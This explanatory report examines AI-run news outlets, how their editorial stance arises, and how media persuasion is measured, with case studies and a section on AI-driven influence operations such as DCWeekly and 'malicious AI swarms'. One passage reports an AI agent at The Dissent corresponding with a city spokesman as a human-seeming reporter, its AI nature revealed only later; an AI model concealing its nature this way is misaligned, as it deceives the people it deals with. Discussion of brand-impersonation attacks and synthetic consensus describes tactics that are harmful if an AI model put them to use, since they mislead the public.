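# AI-run news outlets and public opinion: persuasion, agenda-setting and the risks of machine-generated media

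## What an AI-run news outlet is and how shifts in opinion are measured

An AI-run news outlet is a publication in which AI agents do most of the work of selecting, writing, checking and publishing stories, regardless of what its human owner decides beforehand. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and making choices along the way. A news aggregator mostly collects and republishes other people's work, but *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes newer systems that monitor sources, research a subject, cross-check their findings, write the article and make editorial decisions. The Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya built Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects that has recorded about 30 of these outlets worldwide. Small teams run them, and in some cases one person does.

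Such an owner can set the outlet's editorial stance, or position on issues, largely by writing instructions. Some observers see this as a new means of mass persuasion. Others expect the outlets to change few minds, because few people read them and because news in general may move opinion less than its critics fear. Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms and differing measures. People use "AI news" for anything from a reporter with a transcription tool to a site that no human checks, and a 2-point shift in a town's opinion and a 17% persuasion rate can describe the same event.

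### Degrees of automation

Suppose a town will vote on whether a company may build a data center there, and the mayor backs the project. A local news site could cover the campaign with more or less automation.

| Degree of automation | How the site covers the vote | What a human does before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Human journalists using AI tools | A reporter attends the council meeting and writes the story; software transcribes the recording and suggests headlines | Makes every editorial decision |
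| AI drafts, editor approves | An agent reads the council papers and drafts the story | Checks, changes or rejects each draft |
| Automatic publication under human-set rules | Agents choose, write and check stories, and the system publishes whatever passes the rules | Sets the rules, watches the output, rules on stories that the system holds back |
| No human in the loop | Agents do all of this and settle the doubtful cases too | Nothing on any single story; the owner has only set the rules |

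Only sites that publish automatically meet the definition of an AI-run outlet. Kahn's term "AI-native newsroom" is broader and covers some newsrooms where editors review every story, so the count of 30 includes outlets that fall outside the definition. People still influence outlets that have "no human in the loop". Somebody chose the models, the sources and the forbidden subjects, and that person can shape coverage of the data center without reading an article about it.

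A single label for a whole outlet can also hide differences in how automated each stage of its work is. In *AI for the Media Industry*, Bailer, Thallinger and colleagues adapted the automation levels used for self-driving cars into six levels for the media, from none to full, and applied them separately to sourcing, production and distribution. A site whose owner finds every story but leaves the writing and publishing to agents scores low on sourcing and high on the rest. Bailer and colleagues thought most media organizations were unlikely to fully automate content creation in the foreseeable future, except for some low-profile material. They reasoned that a fully automatic system might need something close to general intelligence, because news can concern any subject, and that media companies would want to keep human oversight of anything with a strong effect on democracy. Fully automatic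 outlets now exist, but the forecast was about established media organizations, and the founders Kahn interviewed include a technologist and a software developer.

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed its substance or it has been under editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

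The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article set fairly strict conditions for that exemption. Human review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the content deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control requires a responsible editor who can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and who does so in practice. Spell-checking, a cursory sign-off, an automated review and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not qualify. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The data center story would therefore need a label at any site that publishes automatically, even if the site has strict written rules and many agents checking one another's work.

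### Disclosure and ownership

AI-run news outlets can differ in three separate ways: how much of the work a machine does, whether readers know about it, and whether they can find out who owns the outlet. An open experiment might state on every page that AI wrote the text and name the owner. A covert campaign using the same software might invent reporters, choose a name that sounds like a local paper and hide its sponsor. The covert campaign is an influence operation, an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it.

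In a mixed case, the data center company could pay for a site that openly states that AI writes its stories but never mentions the company. Readers would probably rather know about the company's interest than about the AI. Article 50 does little about this. The European Commission expects the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find, but only as a condition for publishing AI-written text without a label. A site that labels its articles meets Article 50's duty on text whether or not it names an owner, though other media laws may require the name.

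Some definitions of an AI-run outlet combine how much a site uses AI with whether it discloses that use, so counts based on different definitions measure different things. For its tracker of AI content farms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, requires strong evidence that a site publishes "without significant human oversight". For the detection service it launched in March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) requires that AI produce a substantial portion of the content, that the site not clearly disclose this, and that an average reader would assume human authorship. This second definition excludes a fully automatic outlet that is open about its methods. It also covers sites with different purposes. Many exist to collect advertising revenue, while others belong to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that disguises its sites as local newspapers. A count of content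 farms under this definition is therefore a count of deceptive sites and can't be used as the number of AI-run outlets.

### Five ways a story can affect its readers

Coverage of the data center could leave a mark on the town's residents in several ways, and each needs its own survey question.

The simplest effect is a change in knowledge. A resident who reads how much water the center would draw from the town's supply may later remember the figure without changing their vote. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured factual knowledge, political attitudes and policy preferences separately. In the town, these might be knowing the water figure, distrusting technology companies, and wanting the council to refuse the permit.

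Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude or belief caused by a message. For example, a resident who planned to vote yes reads the coverage and now plans to vote no. Economists often use the word more broadly. In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) include any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behavior, whether or not it works by providing information. A true and relevant fact can persuade in this sense, so a high persuasion rate is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

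Agenda-setting concerns which issues people think are important. Suppose the site runs forty stories on the data center and two on the schools, and residents who once named schools as the town's most pressing issue now name the data center. Agenda-setting can explain this change even though their views for or against the data center have not moved. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, define agenda-setting as a strong correlation between the emphasis that media place on issues and the importance that audiences attach to them. They explain it by accessibility, meaning that an issue comes to mind more easily when a reader has spent a lot of time on it. Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, in *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing*, describe a causal effect, in which more coverage leads people to see an issue as more salient. The difference matters because editors also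 cover what their readers already care about, which alone would produce a correlation.

Priming follows from this, because it changes the issues by which people judge politicians. For example, a resident might give the mayor 8 out of 10 for the roads and 3 out of 10 for the data center. If roads make up 80% of the overall judgment and the data center 20%, the mayor scores 7. If a month of data center stories reduces the roads' share to 30%, the score falls to 4.5, even though the resident's opinions about the roads and the data center have not changed.

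Framing means presenting the same facts so that some considerations stand out more than others. One article could open with the water the data center would use and another with the tax it would pay, with both figures appearing further down in each. Scheufele and Tewksbury call the mechanism applicability. The first article suggests that water should matter in deciding on the data center, and this influences readers only if they already have some idea of the town's water problems or the article supplies one. Scheufele and Tewksbury object to studies that compare an article about financial risks with another about social consequences and call the difference framing, since the two groups have read different content. A strict test would keep the facts fixed and vary only their presentation. For example, one group could read that the center will take 3% of the town's water, and the other that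 it will leave 97% untouched.

Scheufele and Tewksbury also suggest that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, whereas framing probably requires readers to pay attention. If they are right, an outlet whose headlines people scroll past is more likely to change which issues the town talks about than how it interprets them.

Researchers separate these terms less clearly than the data center example does. Some treat framing as a kind of agenda-setting, in which the media raise the prominence of one aspect of an issue. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that their field has stretched framing until it overlaps with priming, agenda-setting and persuasion and explains very little. The questions a study asked its participants are usually a safer guide than the term it uses. "Do you support the data center?" cannot detect agenda-setting. A site with a consistent slant, meaning selection,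 emphasis or wording that favors one side, might also change answers to other questions without changing answers to that one.

### Random assignment

Comparing the site's readers with everyone else in town would show very little about the coverage's effect, because people choose what they read, and residents who dislike the data center may seek out a site that attacks it. Outlets also look for subjects that will interest the readers they have. A researcher wants to know the difference between a person's view after reading the coverage and the same person's view without it, but nobody can observe both. Random assignment lets chance decide who reads what, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, and the gap between their average answers estimates the average effect of the coverage. Anand and colleagues stress that every participant must have some chance of being assigned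 to each condition. Separate experiments on the readers of a respected paper and the readers of an obscure site could not show which outlet has more influence, because the readers had already chosen their outlets.

In a survey experiment, researchers assign people at random to read something and question them within minutes. Half of a sample might read an article against the data center and half an article about gardening. The researchers control the text and know that nearly everyone in the first group saw it. But participants read with unusual care, nothing competes for their attention, and their immediate answers don't show whether an effect lasts. To measure that, researchers have to question the same people again. The examples in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* include follow-up surveys after ten days and after about a month.

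A field experiment randomly varies the news people see in their daily lives, often over weeks, such as by giving some residents a free subscription to the site's newsletter. This is closer to how news normally reaches people, but many will never open the newsletter, and the researcher may not know which ones. Where no experiment is possible, researchers look for unplanned events that resemble one, such as a television channel reaching some towns' cable systems before others. They then have to argue that the order in which towns got the channel was close to random.

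### Units of effect

Studies report their results in different units. Percentage points suit yes-or-no questions. If 40% of the unexposed group and 42% of the exposed group support the data center, the effect is 2 points. For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If residents rate the project from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, and the coverage raises the average from 50 to 52.5, the effect is 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the unexposed group to about its 54th percentile. The 2-point rise in support is roughly 0.04 SD.

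Effects of this size are hard to detect. A simple experiment needs about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 42%. A study with a few hundred participants that finds no effect has not ruled out a shift large enough to decide a close vote.

### The persuasion rate

A 2-point rise could mean that many people read the coverage and shrugged, or that few read it and a good share of them changed their minds. The persuasion rate separates these cases. It is the share of people not already convinced who change their view because they were exposed to a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give it, in percent, as

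f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T stands for the treatment group, which had the chance to see the message, and C for the control group, which did not. yT and yC are the shares of each group that hold the view or take the action being studied. eT and eC are the shares that received the message. y0 is the share that would have held the view or taken the action without the message. Researchers often cannot observe y0, so they use yC instead, which is reasonable if hardly anyone in the control group saw the message or if the effect is small.

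Suppose the site covers the data center favorably in one town of 10,000 voters and not at all in a matching town. A fifth of voters in the first town read the site, and none in the second do. Support for the data center is 42% in the first town and 40% in the second, which serves as the baseline. Dividing the 2-point difference in support by the 20-point difference in exposure gives 0.10. Dividing that by 0.60, the share of voters who don't support the data center at baseline, gives a persuasion rate of about 17%.

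Counting people gives the same answer. The site has 2,000 readers, of whom 800 would have supported the project anyway. It persuades 200 of the other 1,200. Those 200 are 2% of the town, 10% of the readers and 17% of the readers who would not otherwise have supported the project.

Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, add a rate that measures how many of the people who end up in favor are there because of the coverage. Of the 1,000 readers who end up in favor, 200 would not have been in favor without the coverage, so the rate is 20%. They point out that an average effect can be small because few people were left to persuade or because the message persuaded few of those who were. A campaigner would want to know which, because the first problem calls for a different audience and the second for a different message.

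The formula depends on assumptions that may well be false for a partisan outlet. One is that the readers started with the same views as the town. If 80% of the site's readers already supported the data center, only 400 were open to persuasion. The 200 converts are half of that group, but the formula still gives 17%. The formula can also overstate persuasion. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that the usual approximation, which uses yC in place of y0, can even exceed 100%, which is impossible for a share. The paper's interpretation of the rate also requires that the message drive nobody away. If the site had won over 250 readers and put off 50, the net gain would still be 200, and the formula would miss the 50 who were put off.

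Exposure is often the least reliable number, because a researcher may know who received a newsletter but not who read it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow handle such cases by assuming that everyone in the treatment group got the message, which makes the result a lower bound. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, adds a term to the denominator for the share of the potential audience that a message reached. Lowering the assumed reach from the whole audience to a tenth of it makes the persuasion rate ten times as high with the same data.

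For the same reason, we can't tell much about an outlet's power over a town from a high persuasion rate unless we know how many people read it. If the rate stays at 17% but the site reaches 1% of the voters instead of 20%, it has 100 readers and persuades 10 of the 60 who were unconvinced. Support in the town rises by 0.1 percentage points. If those 10 would otherwise have voted no, they could change the result only where the margin was 20 votes or fewer.

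## How AI agents run a newsroom and where its stance comes from

An AI-run outlet has almost no payroll, so its owner can accept a small audience and a gain of ten votes that would be a poor return on a conventional newsroom's wages. The owner may also be the only person who decides what that audience reads. The 30 or so outlets on record divide the work between people and software in different ways. Two of the better documented are RuntimeWire, which the technologist Ryan Merket launched in the United States in May 2026 to cover startups and AI, and Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site published by the software developer Emilio Salmeri. Merket puts his byline on every RuntimeWire story because, he told Kahn, he is responsible for all of them. Salmeri also takes responsibility for whatever Redazione Zero publishes, but he does not select, review or approve any story before it appears.

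### The production chain

RuntimeWire's software watches news feeds, web pages and social media around the clock. Merket (2026) explains in *How I Built RuntimeWire* that the software collects an author's full thread on X because a single post is rarely the whole story. Everything it finds goes into a pool of unpublished candidates. Redazione Zero starts afresh each morning, when two agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news independently of each other. Automated checks then filter what they find.

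Next, an agent at RuntimeWire that Merket compares to an assignment editor judges what counts as news. It sets aside duplicates and stale items, and it handles a newly discovered funding round differently from a rewritten press release. Merket can also start a story himself. For the site's best-known scoop, he found the source material and judged it newsworthy. According to Gizmodo's *An AI Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, he left the research, drafting, editing and fact-checking to the system. Redazione Zero's agents choose stories under a public charter, and a final agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

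RuntimeWire's agents then compare new material with official documents and earlier records, a "reporter" agent writes the story, and a "copy desk" agent edits it. RuntimeWire holds a story if the evidence is thin, or if the system cannot verify an account or attribute a central fact to anyone. Redazione Zero passes its drafts to separate AI verifiers, which can block publication.

Who makes the final decision at RuntimeWire is less clear than the byline suggests. In an email that Ingram quotes in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, Merket described "a human editor making the final call". Yet Forward Future's *What If Agentic AI Is Better at the News Than Humans?* reports that many of the site's nearly 2,000 articles went out with no human intervention. Both accounts can be true only if the final call includes deciding in advance which kinds of story the system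 may publish unread, which Merket does list among his responsibilities. That decision would not count as human review under the European Commission's guidelines on labeling.

Automated checks also miss stories the system leaves out, and those omissions can affect public opinion. A verifier can catch a wrong figure in an article about a town's proposed data center, but it has nothing to check if the system never picks the story about the center's water use.

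After publication, RuntimeWire's software turns stories into narrated videos for YouTube and X, podcast episodes and an email recap. Merket is betting that one person with enough automation can publish more than a newsroom, but he concedes that people still do the deep reporting that depends on calling sources.

At Redazione Zero, at least, humans take part in corrections. Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri rules on every correction and withdrawal. By October 2026 the site had published four corrections, one of them over a misinterpreted fact-check, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (2026). It's hard to know whether four is a good record, because nobody reads the stories before publication and the number depends on how many errors readers notice and report.

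An AI agent at The Dissent, an AI-run site covering San Francisco, has handled a correction itself. In July 2026, a spokesman for nearby Vallejo emailed Devon Park, one of the site's reporters, about a mistake. Park replied the same day that the story was fixed and offered to get on a call. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the spokesman later learned from The Dissent's owner that Park was an AI agent.

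### Volume and cost

RuntimeWire published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, about 2.3% of 71,796 stories, according to figures Merket sent Ingram. Ingram describes all 71,796 as written, but Merket's account of the system suggests that the total includes candidates that were never written up, because the software first collects candidates and then writes up only those it approves. If so, the 2.3% mostly reflects how much incoming material the system ignored and is weak evidence of how many finished articles failed a check. At Moj Kraj, a Croatian local site where the figures refer to drafts, 20 to 30 out of roughly 100 a day score high enough for publication, Abu-Fadel reports.

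On either reading, the surplus leaves a lot of room for slant. RuntimeWire had about 930 items a day to choose from and published 21. If 5% of the 930 favored one side of a dispute, an owner could fill the site with them twice over, and every story could still be accurate.

Merket puts the running cost at about $100 a day, or less than $5 an article. That excludes his own labor, which Forward Future reports as 14 to 16 hours a day. At $30 an hour, that time would raise the cost to around $25 an article. The Dissent costs under $1,000 a month, and its owner, Dakota Carrasco, spends 10 to 15 hours a week running it alongside a job at the investment firm BlackRock.

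It is unclear how much an outlet needs its owner's attention. Merket once ran RuntimeWire by text message from a camping trip, and the site published more than 80 articles that week, compared with an average of nearly 150 a week over its first 11 weeks. One slow week proves little, but it is a reason to think the outlet may need its owner's time.

An outlet's stance can come from the owner's instructions, the sources its software reads, the leanings of its model, or the way it earns money. The owner controls the instructions most directly. The other three can tilt coverage without anyone intending it.

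### The owner's instructions

Redazione Zero's charter bans crime and court reporting. It also bans medical advice, information on drug doses and any details that could identify a minor. Salmeri told Kahn that the rules are strictest where his own responsibility is greatest, so the motive seems to be avoiding harm and legal trouble. The ban on crime stories is still an agenda choice, because it may lower the importance that regular readers attach to crime. The charter is public, so readers can at least find out which topics the site excludes.

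Instructions about tone can also give an outlet a stance. RuntimeWire's software has several tonal settings, including one called "contrarian". The Dissent gives each agent a personality, and Ingram quotes the description of its sports writer, which includes the phrase "no right-coded grift". If the description also guides what the agent writes, that phrase is a political instruction. The Dissent publishes its list of sources, the models it uses and a log of how each story was produced, so an outsider could compare an agent's personality with its coverage.

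An owner can also ask for neutrality. The developer of Moj Kraj scores each draft on neutrality and several other factors before it can be published. The score is only as good as the judgment behind it, and if a language model makes that judgment, its leanings enter the outlet through the check meant to prevent slant.

### The choice of sources

Most AI-run outlets work from what other people have published, so their coverage reflects some of those people's choices. The Dissent's agents draw on local newspapers, city press releases, records portals and Reddit. If a local paper spends a month on a data center and ignores local schools, an outlet whose agents read that paper every day will tend to do the same unless its owner instructs them otherwise.

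The way software combines its sources can strengthen this effect. At the outlet World Pulse Now, human operators set goals and limits but do not pick headlines, summaries or rankings. Banafea (2026) explains in *Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence* that the outlet's system creates a lasting story once enough related reports have accumulated. In one example, it grouped 12 articles from seven news organizations over three days. Details that recur across sources shape the story more than those from a single source. This guards against one outlet's mistake, but it would also play down an exclusive or a complaint that only one small paper took seriously.

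In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) measured what agents do with the sources they find. They built four systems on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the same search tools, and gave each system the same 50 journalism tasks, ranging from checking a single claim to investigating conflicts of interest. No human intervened in any of the 200 runs.

| Design | Average time | Accuracy | Sources cited per task | Citations going to Wikipedia |
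|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task in a continuous process | 36 seconds | 75.5% | 4.2 | 10.4% |
| A fixed chain of five stages | 30 seconds | 76.9% | 3.0 | 16.1% |
| Separate researcher, writer and editor agents | 60 seconds | 84.7% | 2.5 | 20.2% |
| One agent repeats the work until it rates the result as good enough | 35 seconds | 70.6% | 3.5 | 20.3% |

The team with its own editor scored highest, and its division of labor is the closest to RuntimeWire's. But the differences in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066), so the experiment doesn't establish that a team of agents makes fewer mistakes. Software did the scoring by comparing keywords and meaning with a prepared answer.

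Gatekeeping is the term communication researchers use for selecting and filtering information before it reaches an audience, and they have studied it in human editors since the 1950s. In the study by Kraishan and colleagues, the single agent consulted an average of 15.0 sources per task and cited 4.2, so it rejected about 72%. The researchers could not calculate this rate for the other three designs, because the ready-made software behind them ran the searches without recording what it discarded. An owner who builds an outlet on such software may be unable to find out which sources it rejected.

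The single agent also rejected some kinds of sources more often than others. It cited 64% of the high-authority sources it consulted, 42% of the general news sources and 18% of the personal blogs. This habit is sensible for getting facts right, but it also favors established institutions. In the data center dispute, the agent would probably cite the council's official papers over a blog by someone who lives next to the site. Depending on the design, only 2% to 12% of the finished texts acknowledged an alternative perspective. Kraishan and colleagues did not measure political slant, so it is still unclear whether these habits favor one party or side.

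### The model's own leanings

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether an outlet's name affects which news a model selects. They took 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event side by side. For each event, a model received one article of each kind and had to choose one and explain its choice. They ran the test with the outlets' names removed, with the names shown, and with the names swapped, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name. They tested 12 models from six companies.

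Outlet names strongly affected which articles the models selected. Most of the models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles were still selected when they carried the name of one of those outlets. Khan and colleagues describe this effect as adding to a tilt against right-leaning articles that outlet names alone did not explain.

The models' preference for certain outlets may not be political. They may have absorbed the outlets' reputations for accuracy from their training data, and some of those reputations may be deserved. In related experiments, the researchers explicitly asked which of two stories met higher journalistic standards, and an outlet's reputation is relevant to that question. But the outlet's name still mattered when it was attached to the wrong article, so it had an influence separate from the quality of the reporting.

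Telling the models not to favor any source did little to reduce the tilt and sometimes increased it. Specific instructions worked better in a separate test, in which models chose between sellers on Amazon. Telling one model to prioritize price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Shopping is very different from choosing news stories, but if the same pattern holds there, an owner will find it easier to get slanted coverage from the models than neutral coverage.

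Some of the safeguards at existing outlets look weaker in light of these results. Redazione Zero gathers news with models from two companies, but the second model may not be an independent check. In the experiments, models with strong preferences tended to rank outlets in much the same order, whichever company had made them, so two such models could agree because they share a bias. The site's daily editorial, in which an agent explains the day's selection, may not reveal what drove it. When asked directly to compare outlets, models often gave answers that differed from the choices they made when the outlets' names were attached to stories.

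Changing the model could also change an outlet's stance, even if the charter stays the same. Khan and colleagues compared two models that different companies had developed from the same base model and found that their preferences differed markedly. An owner who switches to a cheaper model might therefore shift the coverage without noticing.

Hiding outlets' names from the agent that selects stories would remove part of the effect. It would also remove a useful clue about reliability, which an outlet needs if it reads Reddit alongside newspapers. But showing the names makes the agent vulnerable to impostors. One small OpenAI model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its ordinary name but in only 53% under its X handle, so it was responding partly to the form of the name. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by imitating a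 trusted brand. An influence operation that already disguises its sites as local newspapers could use the same tactic.

All 12 models in the experiments were small or have since been overtaken, and none came from Anthropic. The larger ones generally had stronger preferences, so it is plausible that the models in today's AI-run outlets have preferences too. Those preferences may run in a different direction, and finding out would require testing each model on the specific task it performs.

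### Commercial incentives

An owner can also let readers' behavior determine the stance. NewsSerif, which sells newsroom software, advertises agents that track what an outlet's audience reads and look for more of what performs well. It promises a balanced mix of content "while maximising engagement". Those aims may conflict, because the stories that hold attention are often divisive.

Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, studied how divisive stories affected a European newspaper of record in the late 2010s. They followed 119,913 registered users over 40 weeks and had a language model score all 62,801 articles for "us versus them" language; only 4.8% scored high. To separate the stories' effect from readers' own choices, they used weeks when editors happened to publish more divisive material on topics that some users regularly read. They also compared users in a country holding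 an election with users in a neighboring country that speaks the same language.

When editors supplied more divisive material, each additional click on it in a week raised a user's time on the site by about 11.6%, though this result was barely statistically significant. Users opened more articles but did not visit on more days and were no more likely to subscribe. During the election period, each additional click lowered the chance of subscribing that week by about 1.6 percentage points. Yan and Miller conservatively estimate that the lost subscription revenue was 59 to 176 times the extra advertising revenue.

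The average user cannot have become 1.6 points less likely to subscribe, because the average chance of subscribing in any given week was only 0.63%. The estimate describes users whose reading changed because of the election, and they may have been unusually close to subscribing. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size or the multiple of advertising revenue that depends on that size.

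The study implies that letting software maximize engagement is a bad choice for an outlet that depends on subscriptions. The software would record the extra minutes of engagement immediately, but the lost subscribers would be much harder to detect because the system has no record of who would have paid but didn't. The owner could have the software maximize subscriptions instead, but fewer than one user in a hundred subscribes in a week, so a small site would take a long time to collect enough data for the software to learn from.

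Optimizing for engagement could also move an outlet politically without anyone choosing a side. On one of Yan and Miller's measures, right-leaning articles increased time on the site and left-leaning articles reduced it. Software rewarded for time on the site might therefore have moved that newspaper to the right, or to the left if its audience had been different. A second measure, which scored economic, environmental and international issues separately, showed no such effects, so the direction of the effect may not be reliable.

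Readers didn't seem to want only their own side. When the newspaper published more articles opposed to a user's initial leaning on an issue, that user read more opposing articles. This gives a subscription outlet some reason to stay balanced. But the newspaper was known for covering both sides, and human editors chose its stories. Readers of an openly partisan site may not do the same.

A site funded by advertising has no subscribers to lose, so only the extra attention matters to its owner. An owner who wants to influence a decision and doesn't need the outlet to make money has even less reason to keep it balanced. At RuntimeWire's reported $100 a day, the data center company could run a news site for the six months before the vote for about $18,000 in software costs, plus the time of whoever looks after it.

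## The case that AI-run outlets are a new means of mass persuasion

People who regard AI-run outlets as a new means of mass persuasion argue that someone like the data center company could run one for little money, because a language model can write news that persuades about as well as a journalist's and costs far less. One owner can therefore run many outlets with different names and voices. Readers also trust news stories more than advertisements. If all of this is true, anyone with enough money or government backing can buy influence that looks independent.

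The argument draws mostly on research into state propaganda and fake social media accounts, and researchers have looked most closely at outlets that hid their owners. The evidence is therefore stronger for covert campaigns than for open experiments such as Redazione Zero.

### The reasoning behind the premises

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues make a broad version of the case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Schroeder and colleagues mainly have social media accounts in mind, but they add that fabricated news outlets already influence debates. A group of AI-run outlets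 with one hidden owner would fit most of the definition.

Schroeder and colleagues start from a large Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, which seems to have achieved little. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not blame this entirely on technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust. But they think the campaign shows the limits of human labor, which is expensive, slow and hard to redirect, and that AI can overcome those limits. Those limits explain only part of the result. If a small group of users saw most of the content, the agency had a distribution problem, and a hundred times as many posts might have reached the same group.

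The saving in labor is easier to establish. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the agency's team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, or about 2.5 per person. RuntimeWire, which has one owner, averaged nearly 150 articles a week. The comparison is rough, because the agency's output included memes and comments and its staff also maintained fake personas. At RuntimeWire's software cost per article, 1,000 articles would cost about $5,000.

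An early demonstration cost even less, about $400 according to WIRED. In 2023 an engineer using the pseudonym Nea Paw built CounterCloud, a system that found articles online, wrote rebuttals and attributed them to invented journalists. Paw never used the system on the public, so the project shows what such a system can cost but not whether it would persuade readers.

Cheap software makes it affordable to run such a site, but the cost of changing each mind depends on how many people read it. In the earlier example, the site persuaded 200 voters when a fifth of the town read it but only 10 when 1% did. If running the site until the vote costs $18,000, the company would pay $90 per person persuaded in the first case and $1,800 in the second.

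The company could also spread its message across several sites. Suppose a resident has no idea whether the data center will raise electricity bills and expects any local news site to be right about this 60% of the time. After one report that bills will not rise, the odds that they won't are 1.5 to 1. If five sites report the same thing and the resident believes they worked independently, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the resident will be 88% confident. But if one owner dictated all five stories, they provide no more evidence than one story, and the resident should be only 60% confident. Schroeder and colleagues call this false agreement a synthetic consensus, and they expect people to overestimate how much information it contains.

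Repetition may also persuade people who don't keep track of how many sources make a claim. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, a well-established finding that people judge a claim to be truer after encountering it repeatedly. Older campaigns were easy to spot because they posted identical text many times, but a language model can word each copy differently.

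The premise about the news format depends on readers discounting messages from sources with a known interest. A resident who sees the company's name on an advertisement can do this, but gets no such warning when the same words appear on a seemingly independent news site. Propagandists value this disguise. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russia's use of fakes under the names of trusted news organizations rose by 850% in a year. Other propagandists imitate research institutes. Fortune (2026) reported on the Burke Institute, which OpenAI linked to a Russian influence campaign. Its website featured a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia, dozens of articles with misattributed authors, and experts who had died before the institute was founded. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank.

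These choices show what propagandists believe about readers, but those beliefs could be wrong. A campaign's staff also have a reason to tell whoever pays them that the disguise works.

### What a language model changed at DCWeekly

A Russian influence operation has provided an unusually direct test of whether machine-written news persuades as well as human-written news. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that the operation owned DCWeekly, a site with invented journalists that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators had begun using a language model on about 20 September that year. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after the change, using the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

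Before the change, the operators copied stories almost word for word, largely from the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers identified the model and some of its instructions from notes in its output that were occasionally published with the articles. According to one note, the article took a critical view of American support for Ukraine and a cynical tone toward NATO. Other notes included scores for a story's importance, so the operators probably also used the model to help choose stories.

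Daily output rose 2.4-fold after the switch. Wack and colleagues measured this against the site's busier months, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. It is unclear how much of the rise the model caused. Copying a story takes less work than rewriting one, so the model can't have saved the operators any writing. It may have automated other steps or made more sources usable, or the operators may have decided to publish more. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation, and they do not know what the site cost to run.

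The model freed the operators from relying on outlets that already shared their politics, because they could take a story from a mainstream source and have the model add the slant. Wack and colleagues measured the range of topics using entropy, which is 0 for an article about a single topic and rises as an article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%. However, this measures the mix within each article and may be a poor measure of variety across the site. An outlet with one article each on football, crime and taxes would average 0 despite covering three subjects.

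Another of their tests is easier to interpret. A separate language model gave each article a confidence score, from 0 to 1, for whether it matched a description such as "The text mentions guns."

| Subject | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, which accounts for some of the shift. But guns and crime were still more prominent than before when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended this or it was an accident of using the model. Either way, a regular reader would have seen far more coverage of crime than before, which could affect how important crime seemed.

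To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. After reading an article, participants rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above baseline. The older, human-written articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's credibility also barely differed between periods (by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.513).

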